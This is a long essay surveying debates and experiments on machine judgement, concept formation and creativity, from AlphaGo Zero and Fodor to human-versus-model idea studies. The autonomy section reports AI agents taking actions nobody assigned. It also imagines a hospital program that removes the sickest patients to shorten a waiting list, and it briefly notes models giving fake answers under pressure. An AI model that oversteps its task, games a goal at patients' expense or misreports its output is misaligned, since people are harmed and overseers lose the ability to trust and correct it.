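DeepMind also trained a similar network on the moves of human experts. This network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse. AlphaGo Zero therefore valued moves differently from the experts, and its valuations were better for winning games. It rediscovered corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and came to prefer some variations that were new to human players. Yet it was slow to master ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn in their first lessons, which would be odd if human teaching had reached it indirectly. These results can't settle whether its skill involved concepts.

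### Bounded goals and bounded methods

AlphaGo Zero's goal was bounded, because people set it to win and it could not change that goal to favour beautiful play over winning. Its method was much less bounded, since nobody told it how to win. The design of its network limited what it could learn, but that is different from having to follow rules a teacher wrote down.

People gave AlphaGo Zero the goal of winning, but not the standards by which it rated one group of stones as strong and another as weak. So the conclusion that a machine cannot judge by a standard of its own is true of AlphaGo Zero's goal but false of its standards for reaching it. Much of what we ordinarily call judgement is also about how to reach a given goal. A hospital gives a surgeon the goal of making patients better, and we still credit her with judgement when she decides not to operate.

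Go suits self-play unusually well because its rules are complete and a computer can tell who has won. The philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, stress the difference between such settings and open environments in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), Smith accepts that machine learning can outperform people in confined settings that rules fully determine. But he denies that it can discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment, as the human brain does every day.

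Self-play's success in Go doesn't show that it would work in research, because nobody has a signal that identifies good research the way a win identifies good play. But the system that Wen and colleagues built did learn something about which AI research ideas would succeed, even though that field has no complete rulebook. It answered one narrow question, using evidence that people had collected. A modest version of Smith's claim therefore still holds: in open settings, such systems depend on people to pose the question and record the results.

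Smith and Landgrebe also argue that machines cannot have a will, because every application of AI rests on human intentions, even when the intention is to produce random outputs. This argument is weaker. A child may exist because her parents intended to have one, but it doesn't follow that her judgements are theirs.

### Technical and moral autonomy

A system has technical autonomy if it can use information to reach a decision without a person stepping in. An automatic door has a little of it and a self-driving car has much more. Moral autonomy is the ability to choose goals and to accept or reject them for reasons. A conscript exercises it when he refuses an order to fire on a crowd.

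Ganascia grants machines only technical autonomy, which he equates with a chain of physical causes. But such a chain presumably runs through human brains too, so if it ruled out moral autonomy, people would not have it either. His case therefore has to rest on his other claim, that machines have no will and cannot set aside the objectives people assign to them.

In 2026, AI companies reported that some of their agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had taken actions nobody assigned. Giving a machine a goal evidently doesn't limit it to the steps its makers foresaw. But these reports are only weak evidence that the agents had their own aims, because an unassigned action can serve an assigned goal. Nobody told the imaginary hospital program to remove the sickest patients, for example, but the hospital did give it the goal of shortening the waiting list.

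It would be better evidence if an agent kept pursuing the same goal under very different instructions, even when this made it worse at its assigned task. Training might have produced that goal by accident, like the preference for long answers. Nobody would then have assigned the goal, which would count against Ganascia's claim about objectives. But the agent would still lack moral autonomy if it could not examine the goal and give it up for a reason.

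### How well models judge research ideas

Research has no win signal, so researchers usually test a model's judgement by comparing it with experts' judgement. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had language models propose hypotheses based on recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They had 6,749 of the papers' authors rate the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Three models from 2025 then rated the hypotheses on the same scales.

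The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' was never above 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Most of the models' ratings fell slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling the models to use extreme scores hardly helped. The models judged poorly if the scientists were right, but the scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and this bias may explain some of the disagreement.

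Newer models have also disagreed with experts. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions from published computer science papers with questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background reading. Two human experts and two AI models judged which question in each of 50 pairs was less obvious:

| Judge | Preferred the published authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
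|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The sample is small, and the experts agreed on only 60% of the pairs. A model had also reconstructed the authors' questions from their papers, so the experts weren't comparing purely human writing with a machine's. Still, the two models leaned the opposite way from both experts, which is hard to explain by chance.

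The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues told the model judges to score narrowness, the scores agreed with the experts' preferences. Of all these results, this one best fits Lovelace's objection, because the models could apply the standard once somebody had named it but did not use it when asked about novelty.

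Models may misjudge ideas partly because their verdicts don't always reflect their reasoning. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 research ideas and found that they often reasoned much as experts do but then gave the wrong rating. In *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), researchers used a model's internal activity during reasoning to estimate how novel it judged an idea to be, then gave the model that estimate before it answered. Performance improved by an average of 22% over strong alternatives. A model can therefore pick up more about an idea than its verdict shows.

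Training helps as well. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. When shown pairs of new hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. They note that human reviewers agree with each other about 61% of the time, but that figure comes from reviews of conference papers, not from the same test.

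The study by Wen and colleagues gave people and a machine the same test. For each of 45 pairs of ideas, five of 25 recruited experts in language processing voted on which idea would work better. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, and the trained system 64.4%. The difference is 22 pairs against 29, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, gives 60%. Judging which idea will work is evidently hard for both people and the system, and the experts had no great advantage in being human.

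Researchers also have to think of good ideas, and here the gap looks wider. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. An original thinker would also score badly on this test, but when experts reviewed a selection without knowing who had written what, they gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper.

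### Human judgement is also taught

Turing's question about the seed planted by teaching also applies to taste in research. A doctoral student learns from her supervisor which problems are interesting, and from reviewers what counts as a contribution. Tong and colleagues support this view by citing David Hume, who thought a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Immanuel Kant, who linked taste to a sense of how others would judge. If taste belongs to a community, a machine that learns it from that community is doing what the student did.

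Tong and colleagues trained a model on citations, which they treat as the community's judgement of a paper. Given two papers of similar date from the same field, the model picked the more cited one 82.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. But citations partly reflect fashion, so a model may score well by knowing which topics are popular.

Bao and colleagues offer what is probably the critics' best answer. They accept that a model can learn a field's current taste, as their own model did. But they consider it harder to pass on the way experts keep revising that taste, by arguing over what should count as novel or plausible as the field changes. A student can later reject her supervisor's standards, whereas a model trained on ratings from 2026 will keep judging by those ratings until somebody retrains it.

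This answer gives up the original objection that people taught the machine its standards, which is true of students too, and claims instead that the machine can't improve on them. That claim is empirical, and AlphaGo Zero is a partial counterexample, because it developed better standards for Go than the experts had. It could do so because winning was a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Experiments can similarly check whether an idea works, so a system that ran its own experiments and learned from the results might correct its teachers about which ideas work. But the critics' answer is much harder to rebut when the judgement is about whether a question was worth asking, because no experiment checks that.

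## Can a learning system form a concept outside its starting vocabulary?

Scientists sometimes overturn a field's standards by introducing a concept that the field lacked. According to one philosophical argument, no learning machine could do this, because it can only choose among hypotheses that it can already express. On this view, it may find out which of them is true, but it can't acquire a concept that none of them contains.

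### Learning as choosing from a fixed set

A system's hypothesis space consists of all the rules or functions it can express. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument that learning can't enlarge this space, though he was writing about people. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, reconstruct several versions of it. Its core is roughly this:

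1. Someone who learns a concept forms hypotheses about what it means and tests them against experience.
2. A hypothesis about what a concept means must contain that concept, or something equivalent to it.
3. Nobody can test a hypothesis that they can't express.
4. Therefore, a learner can already express any concept it learns.

In a typical concept-learning experiment, people look at objects of various colours and sizes until they work out that a "dax" is anything small or red. Fodor thought they had only formed a belief about which things are daxes, because they could not have guessed the answer unless they could already think "small or red". *fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, explains that a theory of learning describes how a learner should move between hypotheses as evidence comes in, but takes the set of possible hypotheses as given.

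Rule and Piantadosi point out that the argument also covers neural networks. A network's design determines which values its weights, the strengths of its connections, can take. Each setting of the weights is one hypothesis about how to turn inputs into outputs. Training selects one of these hypotheses but doesn't add new ones.

This matters if science sometimes needs new concepts, as Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In what he called normal science, researchers solve puzzles with shared concepts, and in a revolution those concepts change. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets because both wander against the background of the stars. Once they took a planet to be a body that circles the Sun, the Earth became a planet and the Sun and Moon no longer counted as planets. A program that sorted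 the moving lights in the sky could never have produced this grouping, because the Earth isn't one of the lights.

The French philosopher Gaston Bachelard had argued earlier that science advances by breaking with ideas that seem natural. One of his examples was mass. A child thinks the biggest thing has the most mass, but in Newton's physics mass is the ratio of a force to the acceleration it produces. Nobody gets from the first idea to the second by measuring size more carefully. In *Historicité des sciences et du sujet de la connaissance chez Bachelard*, Pradelle calls such concepts the "conceptual instruments" behind results in mechanics, and lists work and kinetic energy alongside mass.

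So if learning only selects from a fixed space, and a revolution changes the space, a machine that only learns can't produce a revolution.

Ganascia (2022), in *Enjeux épistémologiques de la science des données*, makes the related point that data reach us only through some way of representing the world. For example, people who use a lot of sun cream get more skin cancer, so a table that recorded only these two things would suggest that the cream is dangerous. Somebody has to think of adding a column for time spent in the sun. But Ganascia ends by allowing that a mathematical theory of induction from large masses of data may yet arrive, so he doesn't conclude that machines will always need our help.

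Even if the argument from revolutions succeeds, machines could still do most of science. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) quotes Boden's remark that scientists win Nobel Prizes for ingenious problem-solving, not for revolutions in Kuhn's sense.

### Nine objects and 512 groupings

Suppose objects come in three colours (red, blue and green) and three shapes (square, circle and triangle), which makes nine kinds of object. A concept includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible concepts.

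A learner with a very simple language can specify one colour or "any colour", and one shape or "any shape". This yields 4 × 4 = 16 concepts, such as "red, any shape", plus a seventeenth that contains nothing. "Red square or blue circle" is not among them. The narrowest concept that contains both objects is "any colour, any shape", which contains all nine objects. More data won't help this learner, which is in exactly the position Fodor describes.

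If we add the word "or", the learner can describe each of the 512 groupings by listing its members. It then needs no concept outside its language to express anything it could discover about which objects belong together.

The second learner can express every grouping, but it can't predict whether an unlabelled object belongs to a concept. Suppose we tell both learners that the red square and the red circle belong and that the blue triangle doesn't. In the small language, only "red, any shape" fits, so the first learner concludes that the red triangle belongs as well. In the large language, 64 groupings fit, and the red triangle is in exactly half of them, as is every other object that we haven't labelled.

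To predict anything, a learning system needs a reason to prefer some groupings to others. For example, it might prefer shorter descriptions, and so choose "red" over "red square or red circle". The difficulty is now picking a useful concept rather than expressing one.

The history of astronomy looks more like the second difficulty. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, so people could express the idea some 1,800 years before Copernicus published it, but they lacked good enough reasons to prefer it. A defender of the argument could choose a harder case, such as the curved space-time of Einstein's physics, which no ancient astronomer could have described. Yet a student can learn about curved space-time from textbooks that begin with school algebra and define each new term using earlier ones. In that case, the concept was in some sense within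 reach of her starting vocabulary, although the full definition would be extremely long.

### Adding words to the vocabulary

Abbreviations matter a great deal to a learner with a limited memory, so a new term can be useful even if it is defined entirely by old ones. Suppose our second learner can join at most two descriptions with "or". It can then express 104 of the 512 groupings. It cannot express "red square or blue circle or green triangle", which needs three descriptions. But if it gives "red square or blue circle" the name "dax", it can say "dax or green triangle". With this one extra word, it can express 113 groupings.

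Psychologists call this chunking. Rule and Piantadosi argue that it is genuine concept learning because the learner gains concepts it could not express before. They think a long chain of chunks could greatly extend what a limited mind can express.

A program can create a property or relation that was absent from the original language of a problem, which is called predicate invention. The idea comes from inductive logic programming, where a program receives facts and searches for rules that explain them. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) dates the introduction of predicate invention to 1988. In the standard example, a program is given only who is whose mother or father and has to define "grandparent". It can use four rules, one for each kind of grandparent. Or it can invent "parent", with one rule for mothers and one for fathers, and add a third rule that defines a grandparent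 as a parent's parent. For ancestors ten generations back, the program would need 1,024 rules without "parent" but still only three with it.

The program labels its invention with a placeholder such as "inv", and a person or a language model later supplies a readable name such as "parent". In another small example, from *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025), a program that has only zero and "next number" invents "two after" to define the even numbers.

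Useful predicates are much harder to find in messier problems. *ADVENT* (2026) describes a system that uses a large language model to propose new predicates when the original vocabulary is insufficient. The model receives some positive and negative examples and a list of the predicates invented so far. A program in the logic language Prolog then checks whether each definition runs and how it behaves on the examples, and the results guide the next attempt. One of the invented predicates picks out trains that have a red car.

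A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing already has the concept "has a red car", even if it is new to the learning problem. The system therefore extends the problem's vocabulary by borrowing from the model's larger one, as a chemist might borrow an idea from economics. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) accordingly treats the claim that language models solve predicate invention as a "research programme rather than a completed result". It adds that a formal check can show that a predicate is consistent with the stated premises, but not that it matches any real regularity in nature, which has to be tested by experiment.

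Neural networks extend their vocabulary in a different way. A simple network might assign a number to each colour and each shape, add the two numbers for an object, and answer "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Such a network can express 230 of our 512 groupings, but "red square or blue circle" is not one of them. To express it, red + square and blue + circle would both have to exceed the threshold, while red + circle and blue + square would not. But both pairs of totals add up to red + blue + square + circle, which can't be both more than twice the threshold and at most twice the threshold.

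The problem disappears if we put two artificial neurons in between, one active only for red squares and the other only for blue circles. Nobody has to program these roles, because training can produce them by adjusting the weights to reduce errors. The rest of the network can then use these learned features as if they had been inputs from the start.

Fodor could reply that the network's design allowed for these features all along. Some programs change the design as well. NEAT, which the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley helped develop, starts with a minimal network and adds neurons and connections. Budd and Scarfe regard this as transformational creativity in Boden's sense. Fodor could still say that NEAT's rules determine in advance every network it could grow. But that objection applies to anything that develops according to rules, presumably including a brain.

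### Would the argument rule out human concepts?

Fodor reasoned that if learning can't supply new basic concepts, people must have them innately. He thought that nearly every concept we express with a single word was basic, notoriously including "carburettor". In 1981 he admitted that he was not convinced himself, but by 2008 he claimed that nobody can learn any concept, even a compound one such as "green or triangular".

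The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have foreseen everything people would one day need to think about. Most people will agree and conclude that the argument is flawed, even if they can't say where. But then it can't show that machines are unable to form new concepts either. A brain also has a finite number of cells, and biology fixes how they can change, so anyone who uses the argument against machines alone must find a relevant difference between machines and people.

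Rule and Piantadosi think Fodor misunderstood what a learner can gain. Some very simple systems can carry out every possible computation, given enough time and memory. Turing proved this for one kind of machine in 1936, and people can evidently follow the rules of such a machine with pencil and paper. If concepts are computations, a mind that can do this can already express every concept there is, so learning can't mean becoming able to express more. The same is true of an ordinary computer with enough memory. This reply holds only if the mind is a computation, which critics such as Penrose deny.

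Others deny that learning has to start from concepts the learner can already express. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children first learn "one, two, three" as a list of empty words, then match the first few words to small sets of objects, and finally generalise to numbers they have no innate way of representing. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), she concludes that learning can create concepts that cannot be defined in terms of the earlier ones. She was replying to the philosopher Georges Rey, who had argued in *Innate and Learned* that a child must already be able to express the hypotheses the child chooses between. Rey accepted that learning increases what the child can actually think with, but denied that it increases what the child could in principle represent.

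For science, the first of these matters more. Anyone who knows the alphabet can in principle write down a cure for every curable disease, but that doesn't help patients unless someone knows which words to write.

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, argues that a learner that generates hypotheses at random doesn't have a concept merely because it might stumble on that concept, since it couldn't reliably find it again without storing it. Similarly, someone who dials numbers at random doesn't know your telephone number, even though she could dial it. If Deigan is right, a program that generates, tests and stores hypotheses can acquire concepts by the process that Fodor thought circular. His reply doesn't cover learners that work through their hypotheses in a fixed order.

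Scientists build telescopes, argue with colleagues and collect data that nobody had thought to collect, while a learning program often has only a single table of data. But a person given only that table might do no better, and engineers can connect a program to a laboratory. This difference in access doesn't show that learning itself is limited to the starting vocabulary.

### Larson on abduction

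The computer scientist Erik Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the problem is the type of inference machines use. In FARSIGHT's interview *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, he gives the example of wet streets. Someone who knows it is raining can deduce that the streets are wet. Guessing from wet streets that it has rained is abduction, proposing a hypothesis to explain an observation. The guess may be wrong, since a fire hydrant may have burst, but the person can check and guess again. Machine learning relies almost entirely on induction, which Larson says "can't handle novelty because it's based on prior observation".

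Larson's argument assumes that a system trained by induction can only perform induction. This confuses how a system acquires a skill with the skill itself. Natural selection only preserves what has worked so far, yet it produced animals that guess about the future. Larson himself says that since nature has developed general intelligence, we should eventually be able to do so too. The system in *ADVENT* also proposes explanations, checks them and tries again, the same cycle as in his example.

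Larson also underestimated what training on examples could achieve. He said a language model would not grasp the difference between a person riding a horse and a horse riding a person, but current models describe it easily.

A more cautious critic could distinguish abduction that uses existing concepts from abduction that requires a new one. In the 1840s, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He later proposed another planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's motion, but that planet doesn't exist. Einstein explained the irregularity with a new concept, curved space-time. The critic could say that machines can make only the first kind of guess. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that machines learn by induction.

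### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) claim to show that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that the only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts their behavior. In their view, no such model is possible for a complex system such as the brain, so nobody will ever build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow.

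They may well be right that nobody can predict a brain in detail, but it doesn't follow that nobody can imitate what brains do. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather for a particular afternoon next year, yet their simulations produce realistic storms. In *Why AI will never rule the world* (Dormehl, 2022), Landgrebe says that we could probably replicate the brain on a computer if we perfectly understood each of its molecules, but that we can't write down the equations. The obstacle he describes is therefore a limit on human modellers.

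The argument depends mostly on the premise that emulation is the only route to AGI. Budd and Scarfe reply with the physicist Richard Feynman's observation that our best machines don't run like cheetahs or fly like birds. AlphaGo Zero plays Go extremely well, and nobody modelled a Go player's brain to build it. Landgrebe and Smith accept such successes in narrow fields and argue in their book against other routes to AGI. But they need to exclude every possible route, including those nobody has thought of. Evolution produced human intelligence without a mathematical model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution worked with living matter, not software, but then they would have to show why that difference matters.

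Landgrebe also told Dormehl that when customers used to ask him for chatbots, he said they wouldn't work, because "we cannot model this type of system properly". The interview appeared in September 2022. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which holds useful conversations although nobody has a full mathematical model of conversation. This shows that engineers can sometimes build systems they can't model, though it doesn't show that AGI is possible.

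Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about AGI. A program that invents the concept "parent" does not need to emulate a brain, so they could be right about AGI even as machines continue to form concepts.

### Longo on optimisation and meaning

In *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations*, the mathematician Longo compares the output of language models to hurricanes and clouds. Clouds take shapes that nobody can predict, and we may see an elephant or an aunt in one, but we supply the meaning. A language model finds probable sequences in a huge network of correlations between words, with some randomness added. Longo thinks this produces a mechanised common sense, while new concepts usually come from people who risk going against common sense, as a jazz singer does when she varies a standard in front of an audience. He adds that nobody could have deduced the Sun-centred view of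 the solar system from the data.

Longo is right that a machine couldn't deduce Copernicus's theory from the data, but Copernicus couldn't either. This counts against the view that science consists of deduction from data, whether by people or machines. Optimisation also doesn't always lead back to the average. It tends to when the aim is to reproduce what people have written, but AlphaGo Zero was trained to win, and its evaluations of moves came to differ from those of experts.

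Longo's argument therefore rests on the premise that only a living body, acting in the world and with a history of its own, can produce new meaning. But a program without a living body can group hospital patients in a way that predicts who will respond to a drug. Longo could say that the grouping means something only once doctors use it, and to that extent the dispute is about the word "meaning". His argument is stronger on the question of which groupings are worth having. People look for cures because they suffer, and a program has no such reason to prefer one grouping to another unless somebody gives it an aim.

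Longo's claim that language models can't produce proofs by contradiction is much easier to test. In such a proof, a mathematician assumes that the statement she wants to prove is false and derives a contradiction. A single new proof of this kind by a language model would refute his claim.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Budd and Scarfe quote a recent textbook's claim that neural networks "interpolate well within the space of their training" but don't extrapolate well outside it. Interpolation means filling in between known cases, such as estimating the temperature at one o'clock from the temperatures at noon and two. If networks can only interpolate, it seems everything they produce must lie between things people have already made.

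The argument depends on what "between" means when each case has thousands of measurements. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard geometrical definition. If each case has two measurements, we can plot the known cases as points on a sheet of paper and stretch a rubber band around them. Predicting a new case inside the band is interpolation, and predicting one outside it is extrapolation. The same definition works for any number of measurements.

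In high dimensions, almost every new case falls outside. Suppose we have taken 1,000 unrelated measurements from each of 999 people. A newcomer has a 2 in 1,000 chance of setting a record, high or low, on any one measurement. She has about an 86% chance of setting at least one record, which is enough to put her outside the band. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. For new cases to be likely to fall inside, the number of known cases has to grow roughly like 2^(d/2)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion, and a small photograph has many thousands of dimensions.

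By this definition, networks that recognise new pictures correctly are extrapolating nearly all the time, even when the pictures are compared by the features the network has learned instead of by raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they looked at ten of its 512 learned features, 90% of the new ImageNet pictures fell inside the band. With twenty features the figure was 26%, and with thirty it was 1%.

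This result refutes the literal version of the argument, but it is weaker than it sounds, because even making a prediction about a newcomer one millimetre taller than anybody in the sample counts as extrapolation. Critics who doubt that networks can cope with novelty don't mean cases like this. Geometric distance is also a poor guide to difficulty. Budd and Scarfe reproduce a well-known example in which a change too faint to see makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

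The critics' argument is stronger when it uses Stanley's description of transformational creativity as "adding new dimensions to the universe". In our example, a learner that extrapolates might handle a shade of red it has never seen, but it would still describe objects by colour and shape. To notice that the heavy ones belong together, it would need weight as a third dimension. Invented predicates and learned features add dimensions only in a limited sense, because the system builds them from its inputs. If nothing in the inputs depends on weight, recombining them will not reveal it. A person who could only look at the objects would not discover it either until she picked one up.

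How far a learner can extrapolate also depends on what it assumes. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that reliable extrapolation is possible even for functions of infinitely many variables, if they are smooth in a specified way and the new cases don't lie too far out. A passenger who assumes that a taxi charges a fixed fee plus a fixed rate per kilometre can work out the fare for fifty kilometres from two short trips. If the company gives a discount after twenty kilometres, her answer will be wrong, and she couldn't have learned of the discount from the two short trips.

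## Controlled experiments comparing human and machine creativity

Experiments can show what ideas systems produce when asked, while arguments about hypothesis spaces concern what a learning system could ever express. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2022, usually giving people and language models the same task and scoring both the same way.

### Unusual uses and unrelated words

Most of the experiments test divergent thinking, the ability to find many different answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object. For a brick, "build a house" is an unoriginal answer and "paperweight" is slightly more original. Raters usually decide how original each answer is, so the result depends on their taste.

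The Divergent Association Task, which needs no raters, asks people to write down ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program turns each word into a long list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it in ordinary text, and treats the list as an arrow in space. The distance between two words is 100 × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between their arrows. The score is the average distance across the 21 pairs formed by the first seven valid words, and usually falls between 50 and 100.

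*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse, Bengio and colleagues, 2026) has the most human participants of these studies. It compared 100,000 English speakers, balanced by age and sex, with models released between January 2023 and June 2025, using 500 lists from each model. Several models beat the human average. GPT-4, at its most random setting, averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the people. But no model reached the average of the top half of people.

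That last comparison sets a higher standard for the models than it seems to. The top half includes only people who scored well on this same test, some of them by luck, while each model's average includes its bad lists. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so a model could outscore three-quarters of people and still fall below it.

A fairer comparison uses the whole range of scores on both sides. *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) did this with about 10,000 people from several continents and 200,000 answers from models. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), people and models both averaged about 79, but people's scores ran from about 35 to 95 and the models' only from 70 to 85, so people produced both the best and the worst lists. An earlier version of the study, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative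 potential of human and machine creativity*, adds that models scored lower when told to answer as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie. The models began to produce fake answers when the researchers kept telling them to be more creative.

Haipeng Shen thinks the averages match because models learn from human writing and so should score like people. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4-turbo both learned from human writing, yet GPT-4 beat the human average in the larger sample and GPT-4-turbo did clearly worse than GPT-4. Estimates of the percentage of people a model outscores also vary a good deal. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 above 96% of people when it always chose the most probable next word. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) warn that one model's answers can vary enough to make it look drastically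 more or less creative than it is.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about the word test. It compared the scores of recent models with those of a program that picked nouns at random from a large dictionary database. Using a newer measure of the distance between words, it found that no family of models did better than the random program at any setting.

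Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that models score higher when given the test's instructions than when asked only for ten words, which shows that the models adjust their answers to the task. But the random program doesn't use the instructions, and it scores at least as well. People's scores on this test correlate with their scores on other creativity tests, presumably because people find it hard to pick words at random and have to search their memories for distant ideas. A machine that gets a high score in another way may have nothing else in common with a creative person.

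Nakajima and colleagues therefore changed the task, so that the ten words must differ from one another but also relate to a given word. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random nouns fail this version because they are unrelated to the given word. Smaller families of models often did best, while more advanced ones chose words that were more relevant but less varied. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that training models to give suitable answers has reduced the variety of their answers.

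Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* that size doesn't help much either. They gave the original word test to 35 models, the largest with over 100,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest, and compared the results with those of 26,585 people. On average, a tenfold increase in size added about 1.5 points, and the gains shrank as the models grew. The same thing happened when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 films.

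Both tasks are poor evidence of diminishing returns, though I. J. Good's critics might cite this as another case. If random nouns score as well as the best models, the scale leaves little room for higher scores. The films were also real and identified by title and year, so a large model could recall the plot instead of inventing one.

Models tend to score higher than people when raters judge their ideas. In 2024, *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* reported that GPT-4 gave more original and more elaborate answers than people on three divergent-thinking tests. Some such comparisons may have been unfair to people. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated an earlier experiment on unusual uses, first unchanged and then with better instructions and more time for the human participants. The AI systems still had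 the higher average, but their lead on each participant's best answer was no longer statistically significant. The best answer is arguably the more relevant measure, because a creative person usually needs only one good idea.

PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* describes a pooled analysis of 17 experiments published up to January 2025, which found that generative AI did not outperform people overall. Newer results favour the models more. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), people and models generated ideas either from users' needs or by borrowing from an unrelated field. With borrowing, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 got the highest average originality ratings, 3.83 and 3.76, significantly above people's. With users' needs as the starting point, people averaged 2.57 and every model scored higher.

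Which model is most creative depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.7 came first overall in *AGC-Bench* (2026), but no model led in every field. Gemma 4, a small, freely available model, ranked ninth overall but made the top five in science, figurative language and humour.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Unusual uses for a brick are easy to think up and meet no practical need. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, computer scientists at Stanford, used a more demanding task in their 2024 trial. They collected research ideas about language models from human experts and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and other experts rated the ideas without knowing their source. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent looked up existing papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss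 tournament, the chess format in which players with similar records meet. The experts judged the agent's ideas significantly more novel than the human ones.

The obvious next step was to try the ideas out. In the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea at random from a topic they had chosen. Nineteen got a person's idea and 24 got the agent's, again without knowing the source. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the method itself. After about a hundred hours of work on average, each handed in their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the projects blind. The table gives average scores out of ten:

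| | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone had tried them, but lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant, because 43 ideas are too few. Si and colleagues find significant differences on most measures when they count each of the 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

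Careless work is unlikely to explain the fall, because reviewers thought that both groups had followed their ideas equally faithfully and written equally good code. Si and colleagues also hadn't picked the AI ideas with the highest first ratings, which would have made some fall inevitable because some of those ratings would have been high by luck. However, the researchers with AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group, and it isn't clear whether they found the ideas simpler or less rewarding.

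Effectiveness ratings fell mostly because the first reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work, while the second group could look at the results. The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, because the methods had hardly changed and a method doesn't become less new when it fails. Perhaps a finished paper makes it easier to see what an idea involves and how close it is to earlier work. If so, the first novelty ratings partly measured how new the ideas sounded.

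The scores given before and after the ideas were carried out were mostly only weakly correlated, so even experts can't tell much about an idea's worth by reading it. Similarly, experts in a study by Wen and colleagues did no better than chance at predicting which of two ideas would work. This matters for every experiment that stops at ratings, including those that ask for uses for a brick.

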